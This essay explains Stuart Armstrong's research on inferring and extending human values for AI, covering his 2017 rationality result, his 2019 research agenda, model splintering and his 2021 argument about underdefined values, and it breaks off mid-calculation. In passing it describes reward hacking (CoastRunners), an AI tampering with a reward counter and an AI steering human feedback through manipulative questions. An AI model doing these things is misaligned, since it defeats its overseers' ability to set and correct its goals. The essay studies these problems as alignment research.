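# Stuart Armstrong's "Morally underdefined situations can be deadly" and the problem of extending human values to new situations

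## Constructing a human's preferences, 2017 to 2019

In a short post of November 2021, Stuart Armstrong claimed that human values do not settle what to do in many situations nobody has yet faced, and that deciding such a situation wrongly can cause almost arbitrarily large harm. Armstrong is a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Stuart Armstrong* lists among his interests how to map humanity's "partially defined values" into AI. Most of the premises of the 2021 post come from his work on that problem between 2017 and 2019, when he was studying how a machine could find out what a person wants.

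### Why watching people is not enough

In reinforcement learning, engineers give an AI a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, and the AI learns to score highly. Hand-written rewards go wrong easily. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI learned to crash round in circles because a bug made that worth more points than finishing the course. One remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI watches people act and works out what reward they are pursuing. Compared with a plain copy of the behaviour, a reward learned this way is usually more compact, carries over to new environments, and lets the AI do better than the people it watched.

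People make mistakes, so their choices don't always show what they want. Someone on a diet who eats cake at midnight may want the cake more than the diet, or may be failing to do what they want. The usual methods for inferring preferences assume that people choose the best action apart from random errors, but psychologists have documented hundreds of systematic errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI could infer about a person without knowing how rational that person was.

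They split behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores every action in every state of the world from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each state, so p(R) = π. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The AI in their setting already knows π perfectly, so it can learn nothing from further observation, and its task is to find R.

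Any reward function R fits the behaviour exactly if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The proof is one line long. This is bad for an AI that has to act. Drawing on a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy the AI might adopt, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

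Scientists usually escape this kind of result by preferring simple explanations, and the surprise of the paper is that simplicity does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what they do in each state and 0 for anything else.
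- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action available, and the reward is the negative of that one.
- The person is indifferent. The reward is zero everywhere and the planner just outputs the behaviour.

A program for any of these needs a description of the policy and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because its planner and reward must together generate the policy. The explanation we would accept as reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

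That last step is a conjecture, which the two authors support with qualitative arguments. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Another part of the paper does not need the conjecture. If we flip the sign of both halves of the reasonable pair, so that the person wants the opposite of what we think and plans in the opposite way, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. An AI that relied only on behaviour and simplicity could not tell a person's values from their exact negation.

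Humans infer each other's wants all the time, so they must be using something besides observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call what they add normative assumptions, and an appendix shows where one might look for them. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and he has been betting as if he does. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his manner that he holds the tens, and is calling to flatter him with a big win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If you could read the procedure running in Alice's head and saw that it computed her odds from the cards and called when they were above one half, you would know she wanted the money, provided you were also sure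 that what was labelled "odds" really meant odds.

### Research Agenda v0.9

In June 2019 Armstrong published Research Agenda v0.9, a long plan for turning the contents of one person's head at one time into a single utility function. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

Armstrong constructs a person's preferences from partial preferences. People think with small models of the world, and a partial preference is a judgement, inside one such model, that one situation is better than another that differs from it in a single respect. Armstrong's examples in *Simple and composite partial preferences* include preferring one painting to another and not liking to get punched. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) he described someone who would rather go to the cinema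 with a friend than without. The model contains the film, the person and the friend, and the rest of the universe could change without affecting the judgement. Armstrong admits that treating these models as the source of preferences is a normative assumption that the facts don't force. The assumption avoids the 2017 result because a mental model is a fact about how the brain works, and two people who behave the same way can have different models.

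*Partial preferences and models* defines a partial preference by dividing the variables that describe a world into those the person is thinking about and those in the background. Armstrong later marked this definition obsolete. He explained in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* that it compared only two fixed values, so it could not express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

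At any given moment a person has one or two such models in mind, or none. To get at the others, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, described in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A one-step hypothetical is a short prompt that makes someone think about a question and form a judgement, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a tribe of them today. The person need not answer aloud. The prompt must be brief, and it must be the first in a given period (a week, say), because a long series of questions changes the person answering them. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) considers somebody's attitude to a violin. A questioner can ask one question, perhaps two, before the attitude shifts and taints the later answers. A commenter wondered whether the first answer might be the tainted one, which is a reasonable worry, since most people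 trust their considered views more than their first reactions. Armstrong wants the first reaction because it gives the AI the least room to determine the answer. He expects the answers to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, though not at random. Nobody could ask a real person all these questions, so the AI would have to estimate the responses.

The next problem is symbol grounding, or determining what a pattern in the brain refers to. Armstrong proposes testing this empirically. If a pattern means hunger, it should predict that the person will soon eat. If it predicts sex instead, the theory that it means hunger is wrong. A concept also has a web of connotations, the other concepts that ordinarily accompany it. A cinema usually has darkness, seats and a projector, so a place in the open Sahara at noon with none of these is hardly a cinema. These connotations help when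 the concept itself becomes hard to apply. "Natural" means little in a world of advanced technology, but people who ask for natural products usually also have in mind products that are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in such a world.

The remaining steps combine the partial preferences. The AI groups similar ones and extends each group to cover every possible world, so that a wish to see this film with this friend becomes a general liking for company. It puts the extended preferences on a common scale, weights each by how strongly the person feels it, and adds them up. Preferences about one's own identity are more fragile, so Armstrong suggests combining them by a rule that protects whichever is least satisfied. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences, then adjust the weights. By default, the wish to be thin and the wish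 for the cake both count, but if the person also wishes to care more about the long term, the wish for the cake counts for less. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong preference such as love.

Armstrong's method ends in a utility function, although people plainly don't have one, because he wants the resulting preferences to be stable. A person who prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie and mousse to maple pie will end up with a dessert that depends on the order of offers, and will probably notice the circle and fix it. Armstrong thinks it is better to resolve such inconsistencies deliberately than to let preferences change haphazardly. A utility function can also be arbitrarily complicated. This part of the programme still draws criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of the content of human values and that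 a single scale neglects the possibility that some values have no common measure.

Armstrong insists that the function is constructed. There is no true one waiting in the brain for the AI to discover, and in his view it would be dangerous to proceed as if there were, because no theory that posits one provides a method for finding it. He is equally wary of asking what a person would want after endless self-improvement. On the podcast he imagined a version of himself who wishes to be more compassionate, and whose improved self wishes the same, until after several rounds he values insects as much as humans, and then rocks, and removes the humans for the sake of the mountains. Each step looked like an improvement to whoever took it. So the construction stays close to its starting point. It corrects factual mistakes but not wickedness, and an evil person gets an evil utility function. (How a faithful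 construction could still count as a disaster is a puzzle the agenda raises too.)

### The defect that remains

According to the agenda, human values are changeable, manipulable, underdefined and contradictory. It deals with change by taking a person's values at a fixed moment. Armstrong hoped to deal with manipulation by removing the AI's incentive to influence what it learns, and contradictions mostly become compromises once the conflicting preferences are weighted. He told the Future of Life Institute that these three problems were relatively easy but underdefinition was not. His everyday example is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. The situation has features of both tyranny, which one should resist, and ordinary democracy, which one should tolerate until the next vote. People who have never faced it have no partial preference about it for the AI to find.

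Armstrong said he had found no method of putting preferences on a common scale that had all the properties one would want, but several seemed acceptable. The one he was using sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. Another obvious method sets the best at 1 and the worst at 0. In an example with invented numbers, a person has two extended preferences, closeness to friends with a weight of 2 and comfort with a weight of 3, and faces four possible outcomes.

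| Outcome | Closeness | Comfort | Weighted total (best 1, average 0) | Weighted total (best 1, worst 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner out with friends | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Night in, with a phone call to a friend | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Helping a friend move house | 8 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Permanent move, alone, into a painless simulation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The average is 6 for closeness and 4 for comfort. On Armstrong's scale dinner therefore gets 1 for closeness and −1/3 for comfort, and the weighted total is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 1. Both methods rank the three ordinary evenings in the same order, so someone who watched the person choose among them for years would have no reason to favour either method. But the first method ranks the simulation below dinner, while the second ranks it above everything. This is because the first counts a point of comfort the same as a point of closeness, and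 the second counts it as one and a half. The difference in weighting hardly matters for ordinary evenings, which differ by only a few points, but it determines where the simulation ranks, because choosing the simulation means giving up ten points of closeness for eight of comfort.

Armstrong acknowledged that small changes could have large effects. A future run on a 50/50 mix of total and average utilitarianism (which rank populations by the sum of well-being and by its average, respectively) would look very different from one run on a 45/55 mix. He argued that the quality of the outcome should hardly change even if the outcome does, provided the synthesis includes all of a person's preferences and not just two crude ones. This is plausible when the person has many preferences that bear on the case, but less so for the simulation, where they have few.

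Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, thought the plan had too many hand-designed parts and that large models with a lot of computing power might do better with fewer. On the podcast, Armstrong answered this kind of criticism by saying that engineers can tune an image classifier because they can check its answers, but nobody has the right answers about human values to check against. In the comments under his own post, Steiner conceded that people who agree on all the everyday cases can generalise very differently to new ones, which counts against both his position and Armstrong's. With present technology, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their present organs want the same things, but the first might be happy to become a cyborg and the second would not.

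Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to these forums, objected in the comments on the agenda to Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. Dai replied that he valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to extend that preference, because he could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having such an experience. He considered this a hard philosophical problem, and suggested trying to understand what people are doing when they do philosophy, and perhaps teaching an AI to do it. Armstrong answered that the difficulty was a problem of symbol grounding, not generalisation, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

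The reply shifts the problem without reducing it, because Dai's question is about systems outside normal human experience. By Armstrong's own account, grounding by connotations works because partial models stay mostly within that experience, where closely related concepts rarely diverge.

### Keeping away from ambiguous situations

If nobody knows how to extend a preference to some strange world, one response is to stay out of that world. Armstrong had proposed this a little before the agenda, in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019). His main example is a willing slave race, beings created to want servitude. Our objections to slavery developed around people forced into it, and "willing" conflicts with the usual meaning of "slave". (In 2020 he named this kind of breakdown "model splintering".) Once such beings exist, freeing them against their wishes would achieve little,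 and it is unclear whether anyone should change those wishes. But we can still prefer that nobody create them, and use robots without consciousness instead. Similarly, meat grown in a vat is better than the animal in Douglas Adams's novel that recommends its own liver to diners.

Armstrong therefore adds a rule that a situation gets an automatic penalty, "initially at least", when the connotations around a strong preference no longer occur together. Other preferences can outweigh this penalty. He notes that the connotations that once surrounded sexuality have already separated, and that people can be content with that on reflection. He also doesn't oppose a transformed future as such. The world of Star Trek counts as near to ours because its writers built its dilemmas out of concepts we already use.

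Armstrong admits that the rule biases the result towards the status quo, and that the person whose preferences the AI is constructing may not share this bias. A commenter tested this bias by asking the reverse question: if we already lived in a happier world whose inhabitants could not conceive of liberty, should we change it into ours? The commenter found the cases ambiguous and thought some bias was justified, but still worried about locking in the present. Armstrong replied that the rule fixes only the moral starting point, and that large changes that leave some people worse off remain possible afterwards.

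Another commenter gave a better argument for the rule than Armstrong's own. A powerful optimiser brings about whatever it scores highest. If it badly overrates one strange world among many, it creates that world, whereas if it underrates one, we merely miss an opportunity. Doubtful cases should therefore get low scores. Four years later, someone asked Armstrong whether he now agreed, and he said he believed he did.

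Armstrong keeps the rule in the agenda as a slight negative value for extreme situations that remain ambiguous. He gives no figure, but the size of the penalty can change how situations rank. On the scale that runs from worst to best, a penalty of 0.3 leaves the simulation in the table ahead of dinner with friends, at 2.7 to 2.6, while a penalty of 0.5 puts it behind.

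## What happens to values when the model of the world changes, 2020

Armstrong's 2019 penalty for ambiguous situations depends on somebody noticing that the connotations of a concept have stopped occurring together. In August 2020 he published a post about how this happens. Somebody states a goal using one imperfect model of the world, then moves to another imperfect model in which the goal has no single clear meaning. He called this model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he compared it to physicists giving up the ether, the medium they once thought carried light. They did not give up all the physics they had built on it, and Armstrong hopes that values can survive a change of model in the same way.

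Theorists more often start from an ideal and ask how closely a real system approximates it. AIXI, for instance, is an imaginary agent that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. It would switch easily from classical to quantum physics by moving probability from some programs to others. But it moves probability after every observation, so nothing in AIXI would mark this change as unusual. Armstrong thinks ideals help even less in ethics. Moral realists hope to discover a complete moral system and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither group has one that an engineer could implement. People do have some moral rules of thumb and some sense of how to extend them reasonably.

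### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as temperature or mass. E is the set of environments in which the model holds. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the ones where relativistic and quantum effects make little difference. Q is a probability distribution, written Q(E₁ | E₂), for some facts given others. It can describe a forecast of the next moment or a law that gives the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount.

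A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covers and does at least as well there, by some standard of accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes each description in the new model back to the corresponding one in the old. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, and gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for a mole of any gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and gives 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. One environment in the old model corresponds to several in the new one, and q recovers the old description by dropping the identity of the gas.

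Suppose an AI has a reward function R defined on the old features. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R if R* uses the new features and gives the same score as R wherever the old model applied, so that R*(e*) = R(q(e*)). This condition does not constrain R* anywhere else.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows his main example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and stay dark at night, while bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow. Suppose an AI learns to count rubes from 50 of each, and then 30 blue cubes arrive, smooth and dark like rubes. (The quantities are invented.)

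| Rule the AI might have learned | 50 red cubes and 50 blue eggs | With 30 blue cubes added |
|---|---|---|
| Count red things | 50 | 50 |
| Count cubes | 50 | 80 |
| Half a point for red, half for cube | 50 | 65 |
| One point for cube, half for smooth, half for dark, minus one for red | 50 | 110 |

All four rules are refactorings of the original reward. Armstrong uses the last one to show that an AI can get the human's criterion exactly backwards and still score perfectly in training. This rule does no harm while the old correlations hold. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it infers that the object is also a smooth, dark cube and counts it correctly.

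Some refactorings are contrived, such as counting every red thing except one particular cube that arrives next week. If these counted, any change in the world, even the arrival of another ordinary rube, would splinter any reward. Armstrong therefore restricts the definition to natural refactorings, which approximately agree with the old reward on the old cases and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward when it allows two or more natural refactorings that are not approximately equal.

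Armstrong admits that "simply" and "approximately equal" are vague. Simplicity might mean the length of a computer program, but that length depends on whether the model's features include, for example, temperature or divergence from standard temperature. Simplicity failed in the 2017 work because it could not distinguish a person's values from their negation. The task is easier here, since the old reward already fixes the answer on familiar cases and simplicity only has to exclude contrived extensions. Even so, the simple extension can be wrong. A commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot with a natural rule would take them out and sort them.

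As for approximate equality, Armstrong suggests measuring degrees of splintering, because a single furry red cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs would technically splinter the reward. The amount of splintering tolerated can't depend only on how rare the odd cases are now, because an AI may produce more of them. In a follow-up post, *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes an AI that gets a reward when the law is enforced. The law is fixed during training, but the AI can change it once it is powerful.

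More detail doesn't always cause splintering. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, the AI can widen its colour categories and all the natural rules still give the same answers. An AI can also miss a splintering by taking small steps. Suppose it perceives only colour, goes out into the world, and settles on counting red things. If it later learns to perceive shape, it sees no ambiguity, because its current rule is clearly about colour. If it had gone back to the original 100 objects, it would have seen that a rule about shape fitted them equally well. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always test for splintering against its training data, not just against its latest version of the reward.

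### Honour, happiness and Yugoslavia

Human values splinter too. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour has meant reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and the right to go first, among other things, but people in an honour culture would mostly have felt that it was one thing, maybe even a concrete object. Armstrong also imagines Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, telling his machine to protect women. In middle-class Victorian England, someone who wore dresses in public almost certainly could not vote, or own property if married, and a machine built on that concept of women might well have tried to protect them by keeping them from voting. Armstrong says that advising Homer or Babbage to adopt modern concepts would not help, because ours will splinter as well.

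He expects happiness to be next. At present, happiness goes with smiling, saying that one is happy, certain brain chemicals and a continuous sense of self. In *Reward splintering for AI design* he considers people who cannot form new memories, and a simple program that endlessly prints "I am happy". His instinct is to count the people as happy and exclude the program, but he regards both as judgement calls. If happiness were only a description, drawing the line in the wrong place would make the word less useful. But an AI whose goal is to increase happiness could freely sacrifice the happiness of anyone outside the line to other goals.

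Armstrong's political example is a communist Croatian Yugoslav nationalist. His slides for a talk, *“Generalised” models*, place this person in the 1980s, when someone could be all these things at once because Croatia was a republic within Yugoslavia and communists governed both. *Go west, young man!* (2020), which he posted the month before the post on splintering, places the same person in the 1990s. By then the Yugoslav communist party had broken up, Croatia had declared independence, and loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia meant supporting opposite sides in a war. There may be no answer to which loyalty this person had really held all along, because nothing in their earlier life had made them choose.

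Armstrong argues that everyone's preferences are strong views about poorly defined concepts. We make a mental map of the places we know and attach our preferences to what is on it. He compares this to a dying parent who gives their child an old map and a compass and tells them to go west. The instruction is clear at first but gets less clear near the edge of the map, and neither parent nor child has realised that the world is round.

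We can therefore lose some of our values when our model of the world improves. Many people learn as children that the sick deserve sympathy, and later wonder whether this includes people who are obese. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends breaking "disease" into parts and asking, for example, whether blame would change the condition. Armstrong finds this sensible but points out that it replaces the original principle with another, roughly that one shouldn't hurt people to no purpose. Someone who had learned sympathy for the sick as a duty in its own right has lost part of what they valued. This risk is also why Armstrong studies moral ideas of purity. He can easily see that they are incoherent because he mostly doesn't share them, and he treats them as practice for when his own concern about harm becomes incoherent too.

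Rohin Shah, who summarised both posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed. He pointed out that many paradoxes in moral philosophy come from applying everyday intuitions to extreme situations where they conflict and it is unclear which should take priority.

### What more feedback can fix

Two problems can look the same to an AI. In the first, people have a preference but have not expressed it in enough detail. For example, a robot that should put one Lego block on top of another flips the block over instead, and anyone watching can see that this is wrong. The blue cubes may be a similar case, because if the factory's owner wants palladium, they can have a few cubes tested and tell the AI what to do with them. In the second, the preference itself is underdefined, so people have no settled answer to give. Armstrong says the AI must then find some way to resolve the ambiguity, knowing that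 more feedback will not be enough.

But people usually answer anyway, and Armstrong's 2020 post gives no test for telling the two problems apart. *Reward splintering for AI design* comes close to one. If the AI can predict that one question would lead people to endorse one reward, and that another question would lead them to a very different one, it is nearly "choosing its own reward function and getting humans to sign off on it". This is the worry behind the one-step hypotheticals of 2019, except that the questioner can now predict the effect of each question.

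Armstrong's remedy is to give the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions and have it prefer the honest ones. This works for a while, but "manipulative" is a label like any other, and a sufficiently capable AI will eventually be able to get opposite answers by asking questions that all count as honest. From then on, he writes, there is nothing we can teach it, and it has to extend our values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. This is a large concession, because it leaves the AI to decide the cases that human guidance no longer covers. A commenter thought that an AI would ultimately need some kind of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Until then, the commenter suggested, the part of the AI that chooses the questions could have different desires from the part that makes its other decisions.

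### Detection, questions and caution

The AI must first notice the splintering, and *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to measure it. The AI lists reward functions that fit its training data, giving more weight to simpler ones that fit more closely. It works out how much reward it could get by maximising each function separately and takes the weighted average. Then it works out how much it could get by maximising the weighted mixture of the functions. The difference between these two figures is the degree of splintering.

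Suppose the factory's AI can make 30 more objects and gives equal weight to "count red things" and "count cubes". If it can make only red eggs and blue cubes, it could gain 30 points under either rule alone. It could gain only 15 under the mixture, because each object satisfies just one of the rules. The difference is then 15. If it can also make red cubes, it could gain 30 under the mixture too, and the difference is zero. The measure therefore registers a conflict only when the AI cannot satisfy both rules at once.

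When the difference is large, the AI should ask for advice. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Armstrong wants the AI to use it on questions that distinguish between rewards that fit well but are hard to maximise together. The AI should also become more conservative as the splintering grows. Other researchers had already designed cautious AIs, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. Armstrong complained that these designs have a setting for caution but no good guide for choosing it. The degree of splintering could be that guide, and it would make the 2019 rule against ambiguous distant situations less blunt.

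One conservative approach is to give each outcome a score close to the lowest that any plausible reward gives it. Another blue cube is then worth almost nothing, because it isn't red, while another red cube is worth a full point. Finding the lowest score is easy with cubes because both rules count objects. Scores for closeness to friends and personal comfort can't be compared without a common scale, and the 2019 agenda had not settled on one.

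Armstrong also worries about features that never varied in training. An AI trained to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with humanoid robots, because its training examples were all human and it never learned that this mattered. He suggests penalising situations that would have been improbable in training. Taken literally, this is too strict, since the AI would object to the passage of time and to any human who differed from those in the training set. He would therefore let designers exempt particular features. An AI sent to rescue someone's mother from a burning house should preserve what normally goes with her being outside, such as being alive and free of pain, but it need not keep her free of soot. But choosing the exemptions in an unfamiliar world requires the same judgement about values that the method was meant to supply.

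Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, described the problem in everyday terms in the comments. People tend to feel surprised and confused when they refine their models, and torn when their values splinter. We would want a human assistant who felt like that to be careful and ask for help, so we should try to build the same habit into an AI.

### Changes in the world and changes in the model

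Armstrong had presented splintering as a way to understand out-of-distribution behaviour, and Shah thought the approach could be fruitful for people who want to treat that problem more formally. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, thought the connection was weak. He suggested that a system splinters its own model, whereas going out of distribution is something that happens to it. He imagined a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat would put the classifier out of distribution, but its features and probabilities would stay exactly the same.

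Armstrong's definition covers this case, because he counts a larger set of environments as a refinement even if the features stay the same. But Holtman's classifier keeps no record of which environments it has covered, so it would not detect the change. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since what helps in one case may help in the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. To keep a system from going out of distribution, engineers can improve its surroundings or help it detect that they have changed, but to prevent dangerous changes in its model, they have to alter the learning system. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the options are much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the AI could do for itself without being switched off.

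Holtman's own method of prevention is to define the reward only on the readings of physical sensors and the commands to physical actuators, which no refinement of the model will alter. His paper *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also describes the drawback. An AI rewarded for the number on a paperclip counter can get more reward by making paperclips, but also by tampering with the counter or with the part of its own computer that receives the signal. Holtman reduces the incentive to tamper by capping the reward and adding penalties for going near the equipment. The reward keeps its meaning when the model changes, but a high sensor reading is still not quite what people wanted. Armstrong would treat the tampering itself as splintering, because the number of paperclips and the number on the counter matched in training and later stopped matching.

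After hearing Armstrong give a talk, Holtman decided that the most interesting part of the work concerned changes to human concepts. He asked how an AI would find out that people had started to split the meaning of a moral word they had long used, and what it should do next. He noted that machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty that are good at preventing many kinds of failure, but warned that they would not catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that he wanted to automate the handling of such situations, and that detecting them was one part of the process and a matter of degree.

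That reply doesn't remove the doubt. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to tell what metal an object contains. It then finds that every rube in its training data contained palladium, and that this no longer holds in the wider world. It has detected a splintering that neither it nor its trainers could have noticed before. But until it can identify the metal, its measure of splintering will not reflect the difference, however many vanadium-filled rubes it encounters.

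## The argument of 2021: unsettled values and very high stakes

In 2021 Armstrong turned from an AI that loses a factory some palladium by miscounting rubes to cases where the AI could lose something more important. Shortly before the November post he published a companion to it, *Beyond the human training distribution*, about an AI chief executive. The AI's designers train it to maximise a company's share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions and the price changes that followed. Armstrong assumes they have already prevented the obvious failures, such as the AI hacking the stock ticker.

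The AI has the company make teddy bears that are partly sentient and partly grown from cloned human brain tissue. They work as personal assistants and companions, and the company hands out prototypes at its annual shareholder meeting. Everything then goes as the AI planned. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. Owning them brings prestige, and the teddies also turn out to be good listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

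Armstrong wanted readers to find the story neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and told anyone with firmer views to adjust it until it seemed that way to them. He felt he needed more time and information himself. The brain tissue made him uncomfortable, but he noted that the teddies aren't human and that people already have relationships with less sentient creatures such as pets. He thought he could end up either for or against it.

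Two concepts splinter in this story. Value to shareholders used to move with the share price, but the AI has provided that value by destroying the share price. Armstrong calls this unexpected but not a moral surprise, because somebody could estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the money lost. Whether anyone should make the teddies at all is harder to judge, because people have to rely on analogies (a pet, a servant, a medical use of human tissue) that support different answers.

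Armstrong describes our values in such cases as "under- (but not un-)defined". Most people who think about the teddies will reach an answer that isn't stupid, but it may depend on how they heard the story and which analogy they thought of first. He adds that when people go wrong, they are more likely than AIs to become "actively evil", whereas AIs are more likely to be "lethally indifferent". A commenter doubted this because an AI could know that humans consider an action evil and do it anyway for another goal.

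Armstrong thinks a superintelligence could not easily avoid the question even if its designer told it to leave such products alone, because its plans will have strange side effects. Suppose the cheapest company it could set up would hire someone who would spend their new salary on making the teddies. The AI foresees this and could hire someone else at extra cost. It has to decide whether preventing the teddies is worth the money, which requires a view about the teddies. It faces the same kind of choice about everyone whose behaviour its plans will change.

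Human employers have such effects too, but they can't foresee them. As a commenter on another of Armstrong's posts pointed out, we leave the paths of hurricanes to luck because we can't steer them, not because we don't care where they go. The AI could adopt the rule that it isn't responsible for what employees do with their wages. This rule is sensible for people, but they developed it for agents with little foresight, so applying it to a superintelligence already extends our values to a new situation.

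### The argument step by step

The November post is only a few paragraphs long, and Armstrong doesn't set out its argument formally. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. Existing human values give no settled verdict on some situations, even for someone who knows all the consequences.
2. A powerful AI will have to make decisions about such situations.
3. Some of these situations combine a huge possible good with a huge possible harm, so a wrong decision could cost almost any amount.
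4. Some decisions in these situations are wrong.
5. Therefore an AI that can't extend human values well could do almost unlimited harm.

Armstrong argues only for the claim about stakes. He relies on earlier examples, including the willing slave race, the Yugoslav nationalist and the teddies, for the claim that values are unsettled, and on the companion post for the claim that an AI will have to decide. He never states that some of the decisions are wrong, although the AI couldn't make a mistake otherwise. He also doesn't show how an AI would come to decide badly. He concentrates on the stakes because most of his earlier examples were mild, and he admits that an AI that got them wrong would probably not cause a huge disaster.

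Two readers questioned what was underdefined. One asked whether Armstrong meant unforeseen consequences or known consequences without a moral verdict. He meant the latter, but thought the two overlapped somewhat. The other objected that reality is definite, so only our intuitions about which situation is better can be underdefined. Armstrong agreed. The teddies show how unforeseen consequences and missing verdicts can overlap. Whether they can suffer is at least partly a question about consequences, but someone who knew they were perfectly content might still not know whether it was right to make them.

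### Where the stakes come from

Armstrong's first example is the repugnant conclusion, a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised for total utilitarianism. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| World | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Larger | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion |

A total utilitarian has to rank the larger world above the smaller one, even though everyone in the larger world has a life barely worth living, filled in Armstrong's version with "musak and potatoes". An average utilitarian thinks the larger world is a hundred times worse. Armstrong fears that we might create the larger world and only then discover an argument against total utilitarianism that we had missed. The mistake would be hard to reverse because two trillion people would then exist, with lives worth living.

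A choice can be hard and still have very high stakes. Hard choices matter less when they are hard because the options are almost equally good. This one is hard because on one theory the larger world is an enormous gain, and on another it is an enormous loss, so we could be in doubt even about a world that was truly terrible.

Armstrong also considers whole brain emulations, which are working copies of people's brains that run on computers. These would solve the problem of death and perhaps most suffering, but the emulations might have very different personalities from the originals, or somebody might have subtly manipulated them. They might also lose their own memories after a year of subjective time and have to look at stored images and videos instead. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would live through that year in about nine hours. Memory loss is a clearer example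 of a morally underdefined situation than manipulation, which is partly a matter of unknown facts. We could know exactly what an emulation would forget and still not know whether losing those memories would be acceptable in exchange for not dying.

Voting would cause trouble too. One person, one vote works partly because people can't copy themselves. An emulation that could make a million copies of itself would have a million votes. Armstrong imagines a rule that lets emulations reproduce as long as the new ones share no more than 50% of their parents' values, and says we would want to think about what that meant before accepting it. It is not obvious how to count values. The rule would achieve very little if a parent could pass on its politics and give its offspring different tastes in food and music.

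A footnote in the post gives a historical example. When southern states began to leave the United States in 1860, the Constitution seemed to rule out secession. But according to Armstrong, the question of whether it gave the president the power to stop secession had never come up, and people hadn't decided. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to prevent it. Both had precedents to build on. The question was more legal than moral, but a great deal depended on the answer. Most people now think Lincoln chose better, though they judge this with values that his side's victory helped to form.

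### One per cent more risk of extinction

Armstrong ends by asking, without answering, whether we would accept a 1% increase in the risk of human extinction to avoid brain-tissue teddies, willing slave races, the repugnant conclusion or imperfect emulations. The orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total.

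The following calculation is an illustration and isn't Armstrong's. Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Suppose that a morally doubtful future will come about with probability p unless an AI intervenes, and that it loses a share d of the value of a good one. If the AI does nothing, the expected value is 1 − p × d. If it intervenes, it always prevents the doubtful future but causes extinction 1% of the time, so the expected value is 0.99. The AI should therefore intervene only if p × d is greater than 0.01. With p at 10%, this gives:

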